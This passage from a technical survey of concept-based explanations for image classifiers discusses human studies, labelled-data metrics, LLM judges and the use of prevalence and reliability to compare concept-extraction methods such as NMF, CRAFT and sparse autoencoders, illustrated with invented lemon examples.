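Suppose someone looks through the 20 images in the invented lemon class where "pile" is the dominant concept and finds a pile in only 12. The other eight show single lemons on a yellow tablecloth. If the classifier gets 7 of the pile images and 1 of the tablecloth images right, the concept's reliability is still 8 out of 20, or 40%. But the classifier's accuracy on the pile images is 7 out of 12, or 58%, and 7 of its 12 errors are on the tablecloth images.

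### Whether the examples have something in common

In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues showed people five crops from one class. Four expressed the same concept, and people had to find the intruder, which expressed another. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The 36 machine learning experts were right 70% of the time and the 37 laypeople 61%, so the concepts were far from arbitrary. However, people can sometimes spot an intruder by its colour without being able to say what the other four crops have in common.

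CRAFT can also split an unclear concept into sub-concepts. It takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer. With sub-concepts, the experts found 75% of the intruders and the laypeople 67%, but only the laypeople's improvement was statistically significant.

In another test, people saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose the group it fitted better. They chose the sub-concept about three quarters of the time. This is weaker evidence, because the crops of a sub-concept are a narrower selection and probably look more alike, whether or not they have a clear meaning.

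*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method, also called ConEx, with ACE and MCD. Each of 58 participants saw images with one concept highlighted and tried to find the same concept among five candidates from the same class, each illustrated by ten typical samples. Participants also said which candidates they could recognise and described those in one or two words. The researchers compared the descriptions using the cosine similarity of word vectors.

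| | ACE | MCD | ConEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 58% | 34% | 72% |
| Concepts that people found recognisable | 50% | 62% | 70% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

People thought they recognised 62% of MCD's concepts but matched only 34% correctly, so asking people whether they recognise a concept is a poor substitute for testing them. The matching scores are also hard to judge because participants could choose up to three candidates. Someone who always chose three at random would include the right one 60% of the time.

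ConEx also has an advantage over NMF because its concepts start as words. A language model lists visual attributes of a class, such as "floppy ears" for a golden retriever, and a segmentation model finds them in the images. The concept's vector is the average activation of those regions minus the average for regions showing other concepts. As one would expect, people recognise concepts made this way. But, as with TCAV's hand-picked concepts, the method misses any pattern not on the list.

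Participants also rated ConEx's concepts on a 10-point scale, with averages of 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for how well they fitted the class. Elisha and colleagues report no ratings for another method, so it is unclear how good these ratings are.

Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, tested concepts that initially had no names. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 concepts on CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. Online workers saw the five images that activated a concept most, with the active regions marked, and rated how consistent the concept was from 1 to 5. They rated more than half of the concepts "mostly" or "completely" consistent.

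The study included 908 concepts and 92 control questions, which combined images from unrelated concepts. People often see patterns in random pictures, and the controls could have shown how often. But Wittenmayer and colleagues excluded everyone who rated a control above 3, reasoning that they had probably misunderstood the task or answered randomly. This meant that no control rating above 3 could remain, so the control ratings can't serve as a baseline for the real concepts.

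### Whether people can predict the classifier

A concept that people recognise easily may still not help them predict what the classifier will do. To test whether explanations help with this, Fel and colleagues showed people a set of images with the classifier's predictions and explanations of them, then asked them to predict its answers on new images. The three tasks involved a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, a classifier of leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart, and an ImageNet classifier's confusing decisions about red foxes and kit foxes. The table gives people's average accuracy over three sessions.

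| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Best heatmap method for the task | 82% | 85% | 60% |
| ACE | 71% | 79% | 47% |
| CRAFT without heatmaps of the concepts | 85% | 85% | 53% |
| CRAFT | 94% | 86% | 52% |

CRAFT helped a lot with the huskies and wolves. With the leaves, it was only about one percentage point better than the best heatmap method. With the foxes, people who saw CRAFT's explanations did worse than people who saw none, and hardly better than chance.

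Of the three tasks, the fox task comes closest to studying why a concept has low reliability, because it concerns failures that are hard to understand. Fel and colleagues ran the intruder test separately, so we don't know whether people found the fox concepts unclear or found them clear but uninformative. The second explanation is plausible because the two species share most of their visible parts, so a concept such as "pointed ear" could support either answer.

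In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested how many concepts people can handle. Their 125 participants were online workers, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Some received a list of named concepts, each with a weight for each of four kinds of scene, and ticked the ones they saw in a picture. Their ticks determined which scene scored highest. Another group saw only ten example images for each scene.

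| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the concepts present that people recognised | 72% | 61% | 57% | – |
| Accuracy at predicting the classifier | 65% | 63% | 64% | 60% |
| Median time per image | 17 s | 28 s | 46 s | 12 s |

Concepts were barely better than examples, even though the researchers used only pictures for which ticking the correct concepts would give the classifier's answer. Someone who recognised every concept would have scored 100%, so the errors came from people misjudging which concepts were present.

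Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend fewer than 32 concepts per explanation. The main reasons for this limit are effort and preference, since accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts. When asked to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82% of participants preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% preferred 64.

Dictionaries have since become much larger, but their size matters less to a reader than the number of concepts an explanation shows. ConEx's matching test used the ten most influential concepts of each class, and CFM describes each image patch with about 12 of its 8,192 concepts.

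### Comparing concepts with labelled images

#### Existence and location

If a dataset records what is in each picture, a computer can check some of this without asking people again. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) proposed two such checks for concept bottleneck models. These models first compute a score for each concept on a fixed, named list and then predict the class from those scores alone. The "post-hoc" version tested in the paper adds the concept scores to an already trained network. A concept's contribution to a class is its score times a weight, much like u_i v_iᵀw.

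The concept existence metric takes the l concepts that contribute most to the prediction for an image:

existence = (number of these concepts that the labels list as present) / l

If the top three concepts for a lemon are peel, leaf and wedge, and the labels list only peel and leaf, the score is 2/3.

The researchers applied the metric to the CUB bird photographs, which are labelled for 112 concepts. The most important concept was present in only 49% of the test images, and in 55% of those the model classified correctly. For an American redstart, a bird with a black throat, the top five concepts included both "black throat" and "white throat".

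These figures may make the models look worse than they are. A concept's score and weight can both be negative, which makes their product positive. "White throat" may have contributed to "American redstart" because the bird doesn't have one. That would be a sensible reason, but the metric counts it as an error. When Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by score alone, the top concept was present in 84% of images, which is consistent with this explanation. They are right to prefer the ranking that includes the weights, but the metric should then count a concept as correct when it is absent and the model scored it as absent. NMF doesn't have this problem because its coefficients are never negative.

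The concept location metric also needs a marked point for each concept, such as the centre of the beak:

location = (number of the top l concepts whose point lies in the concept's most active region) / l

CUB marks the centres of 12 body parts, and Aysel and colleagues could link 89 of the 112 concepts to one of them. They tried regions of three sizes. A region placed at random would contain the point about as often as its share of the image, which gives a simple baseline:

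| Size of the region | Location score for the top concept | Random region |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 of the image | 13% | 8% |
| 1/4 of the image | 33% | 25% |
| 1/2 of the image | 59% | 50% |

The heatmaps were therefore only slightly better than chance. Since photographers tend to put the bird in the middle, a region that always covered the centre of the image might have done just as well. The metric is also lenient in that it needs only a single point to fall inside the region. One heatmap for the concept "grey leg" covered a bird's whole body, and it would pass if the region included the centre of the leg.

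Aysel and colleagues describe the metrics as sanity checks that don't directly measure how useful an explanation is. They designed the metrics for concepts that have names from the start. To use them on an NMF dictionary, a researcher would have to name each concept and then label images for it.

#### Overlap and consistency

Wittenmayer and colleagues used scores that don't require the concepts to have names, because each labelled part of an object is paired with the concept that fits it best. They measured fit by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the concept and the part share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. If a concept is active on 60 pixels, the peel covers 80 and the two share 40, the IoU is 40/100, or 0.4.

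Locality picks the best concept separately in every image, while consistency requires the same concept throughout:

locality = average over parts and images of max_c IoU

consistency = average over parts of max_c (average IoU over images)

where max_c means the highest value that any concept c reaches. Take two lemon photographs and two concepts, with these invented IoUs for the peel:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Average |
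|---|---|---|---|
| Concept A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Concept B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| Best in each image | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 |

Locality is 0.75, because A fits the first image and B the second. Consistency is 0.45, because neither concept fits both.

On PartImageNet, where annotators have outlined the parts of objects, CFM had a locality of 44% and a consistency of 15%. On COCO-Stuff, which also has labelled regions, the figures were 45% and 13%. CFM did better than the two methods Wittenmayer and colleagues chose for the main comparison, but its consistency was much lower than its locality. In any one picture, some concept usually fits a part fairly well, but it is often not the same concept in the next picture. With 8,192 concepts to choose from, some of the good fits may be luck. Consistency is the better guide for anyone who wants to name a concept, because the name has to apply across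 pictures.

Consistency is also an incomplete measure, because it averages only over images that contain the part and in which the concept is active. The score of a "peel" concept would therefore not drop if the concept missed 97 of every 100 lemons or responded to tennis balls.

Impurity measures how widely a concept's activation spreads over different parts. With p_l for the share that falls on part l, it is the entropy

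−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

averaged over images and then concepts. A concept that falls entirely on one part scores 0. With natural logarithms, one that splits 90% to 10% between two parts scores 0.33, which is also CFM's average on PartImageNet. The background counts as a part, so a concept that responds only to backgrounds gets a perfect score.

| Test | Labels it needs | Does the concept need a name? |
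|---|---|---|
| Existence | The named concepts present in each image | Yes |
| Location | A point for each named concept | Yes |
| Locality, consistency and impurity | Outlines of parts or regions | No |

### How the labelled dataset changes the explanation

All these checks are limited by the labels they use. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that results depend heavily on the choice of "probe dataset", their term for a labelled collection that researchers use to find or name concepts. They labelled 123 neurons of a scene classifier first with ADE20K and then with Pascal, another annotated collection. The two labels were very different for 60 of the neurons. For example, one neuron was labelled "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal.

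They also trained concept vectors for the same 32 concepts on both datasets. The vectors detected their concepts well, but the two vectors for each concept pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences in the datasets' content are responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20K's. They recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training data.

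They also found that the concepts were often harder for a network to learn than the classes they were meant to explain. For example, the class "bathroom" was explained through toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, and each of these was harder for a network to detect than a bathroom. This is a good reason to doubt that the classifier could be using the named concepts, but it is not proof, because several unreliable clues can add up to a reliable answer.

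CRAFT and similar methods avoid part of the problem by taking concepts from images of the class itself. ConEx and CFM replace the fixed list of labels with a language model or a large vocabulary. But someone still has to decide what a concept means from a limited set of pictures.

### Language models as judges

Human studies are slow, so researchers have begun to use multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, as judges. Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) checked such judges against people in *CBX-Bench*. For each of 300 images, three people compared the explanations of three concept bottleneck models in pairs, choosing the more useful one or declaring a tie. All three people agreed on only 31% of the 900 pairs.

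Five small open-weight models then scored every explanation from 1 to 9, and the researchers added up the scores. When ties were excluded, the totals agreed with the human preference 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement rose to 83% where the people had been unanimous. When ties were included, agreement was 57%, compared with 35% for guessing.

The best single model reached 63% on the pairs without ties, while a majority vote of the five reached only 52%. The vote probably did badly because a model often gives two explanations the same score, and a tie always counts as wrong when people had a preference. Totals tie less often, so part of their advantage may come from avoiding ties and not from better judgement. The 71% is also probably slightly too high, because Karadag and colleagues used the same human answers to choose the scoring method.

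These judges may be good enough to rank methods over many images, but not to settle a dispute about one concept. They see the picture, the true class, the prediction and a list of named concepts, but not the classifier's activations, so a plausible list can score well even if it is unfaithful. An NMF concept would also need a name before they could judge it, and a wrong name could change the score.

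### Choosing a name

Wittenmayer and colleagues named each of CFM's concepts automatically by choosing the word or phrase whose vector was closest to the concept's, which is possible because CLIP represents images and text in the same space. For specific concepts, they first added the vectors of the more general concepts that occur with them. They then asked online workers to name the same concepts in one or two words. The automatic names were closer in meaning to the workers' names than random names were, and the difference was far larger than chance would explain. This is a weak test, because for a concept that responds to huskies, even "wolf" would be closer to the workers' name than a random name would. An ordinary ResNet50 has no text vectors, so naming its concepts this way would require another model to describe the crops.

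People and programs usually name a concept from its strongest examples. CFM's raters, for instance, saw the top five images for each concept. But a concept can also be dominant in images where its coefficient is only moderate, and those images count just as much towards its prevalence and reliability.

Before settling on a name, a researcher should therefore look at the whole range. One way is to sort held-out images by the concept's coefficient, divide the nonzero ones into five equal groups, and draw 20 at random from each, plus 20 with a coefficient of zero. Someone who has not seen the top examples then goes through all 120 in mixed order and says whether the name applies. For "peel texture", the invented results might be:

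| Coefficient | Images that clearly show peel texture |
|---|---|
| Highest fifth | 20 of 20 |
| Second fifth | 18 of 20 |
| Middle fifth | 11 of 20 |
| Fourth fifth | 6 of 20 |
| Lowest nonzero fifth | 4 of 20 |
| Zero | 3 of 20 |

A researcher who looked only at the top images would have thought the name was perfect, but it doesn't fit almost half of the middle group. If those mismatches are mostly yellow walls and tablecloths, "yellow surface" may be a better name, which the researcher can test on a fresh sample. The images with a coefficient of zero can show that a name is too broad. If 15 of those 20 images clearly showed peel, the concept would cover only some kinds of peel, perhaps peel in bright light.

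It is also worth sampling 20 images in which the concept is dominant, because such images determine the two published numbers. If only 12 of them show peel, the researcher can still report the concept's prevalence, but shouldn't describe it as the share of lemons that the classifier recognises by their peel.

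## Using prevalence and reliability to compare extraction methods

Fel and colleagues used their five dictionary metrics to choose NMF over PCA and K-Means. They computed prevalence and reliability only afterward, to describe classes such as espresso and lemon. Since anyone can compute these two measures for any dictionary, they also look like natural scores for comparing dictionaries, such as those that NMF and a sparse autoencoder produce from the same images of lemons.

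### Later uses of the two measures

Fel's thesis repeats the lemon result. Several later projects compute a measure close to prevalence or reliability, though usually not to rank extraction methods.

One of the closest methods is *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025), a tool for finding biases in labelled image collections. It trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations for ImageNet and measures the "strength" of each concept in a class by averaging the concept's coefficient over the patches of each image and then over the images of the class. Choi and Lim report that about 75% of the images labelled "leatherback sea turtle" show a beach and only 15% show the animal under water.

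Strength resembles a mean coefficient u_i and takes no account of the classifier's weights. Asphalt would therefore have a high strength in the police van class, although it hardly affects the decision. To separate essential concepts from background, Choi and Lim mask parts of the images and compute two ratios:

necessity = average of P(whole image) / P(image without the concept)

sufficiency = average of P(concept alone) / P(whole image)

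Here P is the similarity between CLIP's vector for the image and its vector for the class name. If P is 0.30 for a turtle photograph, 0.25 without the shell and 0.27 with only the shell, the shell's necessity is 0.30/0.25 = 1.2 and its sufficiency is 0.27/0.30 = 0.9. A concept counts as essential if the mean of its necessity and sufficiency is far enough above the average for the class. The remaining concepts count as biases if their strength is unusually high.

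Choi and Lim also sort test images into groups by their concepts and measure how much a classifier's accuracy falls on groups that are unusual for the class. This measure is similar to reliability but forms the groups differently. Because the groups come from CLIP rather than the classifier under test, they are the same for every classifier, which makes them better suited to comparing classifiers than to comparing dictionaries.

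The weights of Dreyer and colleagues' prototypes are a counterpart to prevalence, and the classifier's accuracy within each prototype would be a counterpart to reliability. But Dreyer and colleagues compare ways of computing the relevances using faithfulness, stability, sparseness, outlier detection and a new measure called coverage.

Two botanical websites show concepts without giving their prevalence or reliability. Serre Lab's LeafLineage ranks the concepts of each class by importance. *Fossil Leaf Lens*, by Rodriguez, Fel and colleagues, lists a model's five most likely plant families for fossil leaves from a site in Colorado and shows the concepts behind each prediction. Reliability can't be calculated for many of these fossils because they have no agreed identification to check the predictions against. The website lets experts mark which of the five families are plausible, and their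 answers could eventually serve as a rough substitute for labels.

### Why average reliability cannot rank methods

Averaging reliability over a dictionary's concepts, weighted by prevalence, gives every dictionary the same score on the same images. The sum identity shows that this average always equals the classifier's accuracy on the class. In the invented class of 200 lemons, the score is 86.5% for any dictionary that gives every image a dominant concept.

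A plain average, which counts every concept equally, does vary. It can also favour the worse dictionary. The table compares the 200-lemon example with a random dictionary that sorts the same images into three arbitrary groups:

| | Extracted dictionary | Random dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Largest group | 138 of 150 correct (92%) | 87 of 100 correct (87%) |
| Middle group | 27 of 30 correct (90%) | 51 of 60 correct (85%) |
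| Smallest group | 8 of 20 correct (40%) | 35 of 40 correct (87.5%) |
| **Average weighted by prevalence** | **86.5%** | **86.5%** |
| **Plain average** | **74%** | **86.5%** |

The random dictionary has the higher plain average because each of its groups mixes easy and difficult images. The extracted dictionary loses 12 points because it isolates the piles, even though isolating them is the most useful thing it does.

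Rare concepts also have too much influence on the plain average. Suppose the extracted dictionary had a fourth concept, dominant in only one image, where peel was dominant before. The plain average would rise from 74% to 80% if the classifier got that image right, and fall to 56% if it got it wrong.

### What can differ between dictionaries

The average is fixed, but the reliabilities can lie close to it or far from it. A group of m images drawn at random from a class with accuracy p has a reliability with a standard deviation of

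√(p(1 − p)/m)

For random groups of 20 lemon images, with a class accuracy of 86.5%, the standard deviation of the group's accuracy is about 7.6 percentage points. The 40% accuracy for the "pile" concept is 46.5 points below the class's accuracy, or about six standard deviations. Fewer than one in 500,000 random groups of 20 would have accuracy this low.

To describe a whole dictionary, a researcher can combine the deviations of all its concepts, weighted by prevalence:

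spread² = sum over concepts of prevalence_i × (reliability_i − accuracy)²

The spread for the extracted dictionary is 15.5 points, nearly all of it from pile. Spread² divided by accuracy × (1 − accuracy) is easier to interpret, because it is the share of the variation between right and wrong answers that the groups account for. This share is 0 if every concept has the same reliability, and 1 if the classifier is either always right or always wrong within each group. For the extracted dictionary, it is 21%.

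Random groups also account for some of the variation. With n images in k groups, their share is on average

(k − 1) / (n − 1)

whatever the sizes of the groups, as long as none is empty. For 200 images at 86.5% accuracy, this gives:

| Concepts dominant in at least one image | Share from random groups | Corresponding spread |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 3.4 points |
| 10 | 5% | 7.3 points |
| 25 | 12% | 11.9 points |
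| 50 | 25% | 17.0 points |

Fifty random groups therefore have a larger spread than the three concepts that isolate the piles, so comparing raw spreads would favour the method with the most concepts. The simplest correction is to shuffle the record of right and wrong answers among the images a few thousand times, recompute the share each time, and compare the real share with the shuffled ones.

#### Whether a larger spread is better

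Even a spread well above chance is not a general measure of quality. If a classifier's errors are unrelated to the concepts it uses, perhaps because they come from wrong labels scattered across the class, a good dictionary should have almost no spread. An extraction method with access to the classifier's mistakes could select directions that separate the wrong answers from the right ones. Those directions would have a large spread on those images but might explain little about how the classifier recognises lemons.

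The spread does matter to a researcher who wants to find errors, but there is a more direct test for that purpose. The researcher can pick the concept with the lowest reliability on one set of images, look at 20 images from a second set where that concept is dominant, and count the errors. If the reliability of pile stayed at 40% on the second set, the researcher would expect to find 12 errors, compared with 2.7 in 20 lemons drawn at random. The researcher can then compare two dictionaries by the number of errors found in 20 images for each.

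They should also be compared with the classifier's own confidence, since looking at the 20 images with the lowest top probability may reveal just as many errors without any dictionary. The dictionary would still help suggest what the errors have in common.

### How the extraction method shapes the numbers

Prevalence can differ between two methods even when both describe the classifier equally well, because each method's rules affect how often a concept can come first.

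#### Splitting a concept

In the three-photograph example, peel contributes 3.0, 2.0 and 1.5 to the lemon logit. Suppose another dictionary contains two copies of the peel vector, each with half the coefficient. The rebuilt activations and the rebuilt logit are exactly the same, but each copy now contributes only 1.5, 1.0 and 0.75:

| | Each half of peel | Wedge | Pile | Dominant concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
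| Photograph 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Peel (tie between the halves) |
| Photograph 2 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.4 | Wedge |
| Photograph 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 1.6 | Pile |

The prevalence of wedge rises from 0% to 33%, and the combined prevalence of the two halves of peel falls from 67% to 33%. Wedge also now has a reliability, based on a photograph that used to count towards peel. The logit shares are the same as before if the researcher adds the two halves of peel together.

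If the peel concept's contribution is split equally between two copies, peel stays dominant only where it originally contributed more than twice as much as the next concept. Extraction methods rarely produce exact copies, but two similar concepts, such as bright peel and shaded peel, can have the same effect.

Extracting more concepts makes such splits more likely. It also lowers the minimum prevalence of the most prevalent concept, which must be dominant in at least 1/k of the images if there are k concepts and every image has a dominant one. Kumar and Ahuja note that researchers usually choose k arbitrarily, with 10 concepts in ICE and 25 in CRAFT and ACE. The minimum is therefore 10% for ICE and 4% for CRAFT and ACE, so prevalence could differ considerably between two methods at their usual settings even if they found equally strong concepts.

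#### K-Means and PCA

K-Means describes each image by one concept with a coefficient of 1, so that concept's importance score is v_iᵀw and every other score is 0. The image's cluster is therefore dominant whenever v_iᵀw is positive, and a concept's prevalence is then its cluster's share of the images. If the clusters contain 150, 30 and 20 lemons and all three scores are positive, the prevalences are 75%, 15% and 10%.

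The condition usually holds. The centre of a cluster is the average of its activations, so v_iᵀw is the average logit of the cluster's images minus the constant b. This product is negative only if these images have a lower logit, on average, than an image with no activations.

A prevalence from K-Means is thus a count of similar images, and the similarity may come from activations that hardly affect the lemon logit. If half the lemons lie on grass and half on tables, K-Means may well separate them by background, and each background would get a prevalence of about 50%. NMF could describe the same images with one peel concept that is dominant in nearly all of them. Both results would be correct, but the difference between them comes from the rules of the two methods. (ACE clusters segments instead of whole images, so this applies only to K-Means on whole images.)

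PCA changes the meaning of prevalence in another way. If the software subtracts the average activations first, the contribution of the average lemon belongs to no concept:

y ≈ b + (average activations)ᵀw + u₁v₁ᵀw + … + u_kv_kᵀw

PCA subtracts the average, so each concept's coefficients and importance scores average zero over the images used to fit it. If peel adds exactly 3 to the logit of every lemon, all of that 3 is in the average, and peel never becomes a concept. With NMF and a zero baseline, peel could have a prevalence of 100%. To compare the two methods, a researcher should either run PCA without subtracting the average or use the average image as the baseline for both.

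#### A dictionary with one concept

The extreme case is a dictionary with only one concept, the direction of the class's own weight vector:

v = w/‖w‖, with coefficient u = aᵀw/‖w‖

The concept's importance score is u vᵀw = aᵀw, which is the classifier's logit minus the constant b. Adding b back reproduces the logit exactly, and Kumar and Ahuja use one such concept per class as their perfect explanation. The concept's prevalence is 100% if every logit is above b. Its reliability is the classifier's accuracy on the whole class, 86.5% for the invented lemons, and its spread is zero.

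A researcher who preferred high prevalence or low SURF error would choose this dictionary over any other, but would learn from it only that the classifier predicts "lemon" when the lemon logit is high. The images that express the concept most strongly are those with the highest lemon logits, and they may have little else in common.

In the St Bernard example, with activations (1.1, 4.0, 0.9) and weights (3, 0.1, 2), the one-concept dictionary reconstructs the activations as about (1.27, 0.04, 0.85). This gives exactly the original logit, 5.5, but the relative ℓ2 error is 0.93. Grass almost disappears because it has almost no weight. Losing grass is harmless for explaining the logit, but the dictionary also merges the first and third activations into one fixed mixture, so it can no longer show which of them mattered in a particular photograph.

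### Setting up a fair comparison

Comparisons of extraction methods have lacked common rules. Kumar and Ahuja point out that ACE, MCD, HU-MCD and CRAFT each removed concepts in a different way to test faithfulness, so their published scores are not comparable. Prevalence and reliability scores would not be comparable either if researchers computed them on different images and with different settings.

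#### The same images, layer and importance method

Every method should be evaluated on the same images, because changing the images can alter prevalence and reliability even if the dictionary stays the same. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed how much the choice of dataset affects the names of concepts, and it can affect their prevalence just as easily. The images must also include some that the classifier gets wrong. If all of them were correctly classified, like those Bhusal and colleagues used to test FACE, every concept would have a reliability of 100%.

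The comparison in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) is a good model for the rest of the set-up. The paper presents LAD (Language-Anchored Decomposition), which names each concept, and compares it with ICE, CRAFT and FACE using the same networks, preprocessing, data splits and number of concepts. It covers 500 ImageNet classes with a ResNet34 and 364 of the 365 Places365 scene categories with a ResNet50. The missing category had an accuracy of 0%, so every concept in it would also have had a reliability of 0%.

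Using many classes is important because the better method may vary from one class to the next. If two methods are equally good, a given one will still do better in at least 7 of 10 classes about 17% of the time. Doing better in at least 350 of 500 by chance is practically impossible, unless the results for different classes depend strongly on one another.

The choice of network can exclude some methods. Kumar and Ahuja ran one of their tests on a vision transformer that estimates people's ages. Its activations can be negative, so ICE and CRAFT, which use NMF, could not run on it. For this and other reasons, the test included only two of their seven methods.

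The comparison should also use the same importance method for every extraction method. CRAFT normally uses Sobol indices and ICE uses gradients. If each kept its own importance method, much of the difference in prevalence could come from the importance scores rather than the concepts. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline works for all the extraction methods at the last layer.

#### The number of concepts

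Two methods can have "the same number of concepts" in the whole dictionary, in each image, or across a set of images. NMF may have ten concepts for lemons alone, while a sparse autoencoder has thousands for all of ImageNet but uses only ten in any one image. Across 200 images of lemons, it might use 300 different concepts. Matching dictionary sizes would put the autoencoder at a disadvantage, while matching the number per image would allow it a different set of concepts for each image.

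There is no perfect answer, so it is best to run each method at several sizes and plot the results against the number of concepts that are dominant in at least one image. The chance level of the spread also depends on that number. If NMF beats the autoencoder with both 10 and 30 dominant concepts, that is much more convincing than a win in a single comparison.

#### Held-out images and repeated runs

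The researcher should fit each method's dictionary to one set of images and compute the scores on another, as Kumar and Ahuja did in their benchmark. They should also repeat the extraction with different random seeds. If the prevalence of peel varies from 70% to 90% between runs of NMF, a prevalence of 78% from one run of a sparse autoencoder is no evidence that the methods differ.

However, changing the seed may not affect the results. FACE starts from a matrix decomposition called NNDSVD. The basic form of NNDSVD depends only on the data, so it gives every run on the same images the same starting point. The results will then agree for the reason Brzozowski and Chung gave for Archetypal SAEs. The researcher should also vary the starting point or draw new samples of images.

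Comparing two runs concept by concept requires matching their concepts, which is hard if a concept has split. It is easier to compare how the runs group the images. The adjusted Rand index does this without matching, based on how often the two dictionaries both put a pair of lemon images in the same group or both put them in different groups. It is 1 if the groups are identical and about 0 if they are random.

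#### Whether the measures are consistent

*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) proposes testing the measures themselves with methods borrowed from psychology. Test-retest reliability computes a measure twice for each concept and correlates the results. Subset consistency checks whether different parts of the data give similar scores. Measures that depend on human judges can also be tested for agreement between raters.

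The first of these is of little use here because, with a fixed dictionary and fixed images, the procedure at the last layer gives the same prevalence every time. Subset consistency is more informative. For example, the researcher could split the 200 lemon images in half and find that the classifier gets 3 of 10 pile images right in one half and 5 of 10 in the other. If the ranking of methods reverses between the halves, it is too unreliable to publish.

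A high correlation between the halves can hide differences in prevalence. If peel has a prevalence of about 75% in both halves and the other two concepts, wedge and pile, have 10–15%, the correlation will be close to 1 even if wedge and pile swap ranks. Looking at the difference for each concept is safer.

#### A random dictionary

Every comparison should include a dictionary of random vectors as a baseline. Shuffling the right and wrong answers, as described above, shows what spread to expect from groups unrelated to the errors. Random vectors are a harder test than shuffling because they still tend to group similar images together. Images with similar activations tend to have similar coefficients for any set of vectors, so they often share a dominant concept. If lemons in piles have unusual activations, even random vectors may partly separate them from other images.

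For NMF, a control can use the activations of k randomly chosen lemons as the concepts and fit non-negative coefficients in the usual way. This is better than filling each vector with random numbers between 0 and 1, because such vectors are very similar to one another, with a typical cosine of about 0.75, and NMF can easily outperform them. If NMF isolates the errors no better than the k lemons do, the spread comes from the activations and not from anything NMF has found.

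#### Other tests

The researcher should then report the results alongside those for stability, faithfulness and human recognition for the same dictionaries. The one-concept dictionary, for example, is perfectly stable and faithful, and only its reconstruction error, its lack of spread and probably a test with people would show that it explains nothing. There is a strong case for a method that isolates the classifier's errors, finds the same concepts across runs and produces recognisable examples of them, even if its prevalences look less impressive than a rival's.

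### What to report

The counts are more useful than the percentages, because readers can use them to compute intervals, combine split concepts and check the identity with the classifier's accuracy. A complete comparison would give, for each method:

- the network, the layer, and the output that the importance scores explain
- the number of images used for fitting and for scoring, and whether they are labelled or predicted members of the class
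- the size of the dictionary, the average number of concepts active in an image, and the number dominant in at least one
- the importance method, its baseline, and the treatment of ties and of images without a positive score
- for each concept, the number of images in which it is dominant and the number of these that the classifier gets right, with an interval for its reliability
- each concept's share of the logit, and the number of images in which the runner-up came within 10% of the winner
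- the average gap between the real logit and the sum of the importance scores and the constant, separately for correct and incorrect answers
- the share of the variation in correct answers that the groups account for, next to the shares for shuffled answers and a random dictionary
- the range of all these results over repeated runs, with a description of what changed between the runs
- the results for stability, faithfulness and human recognition
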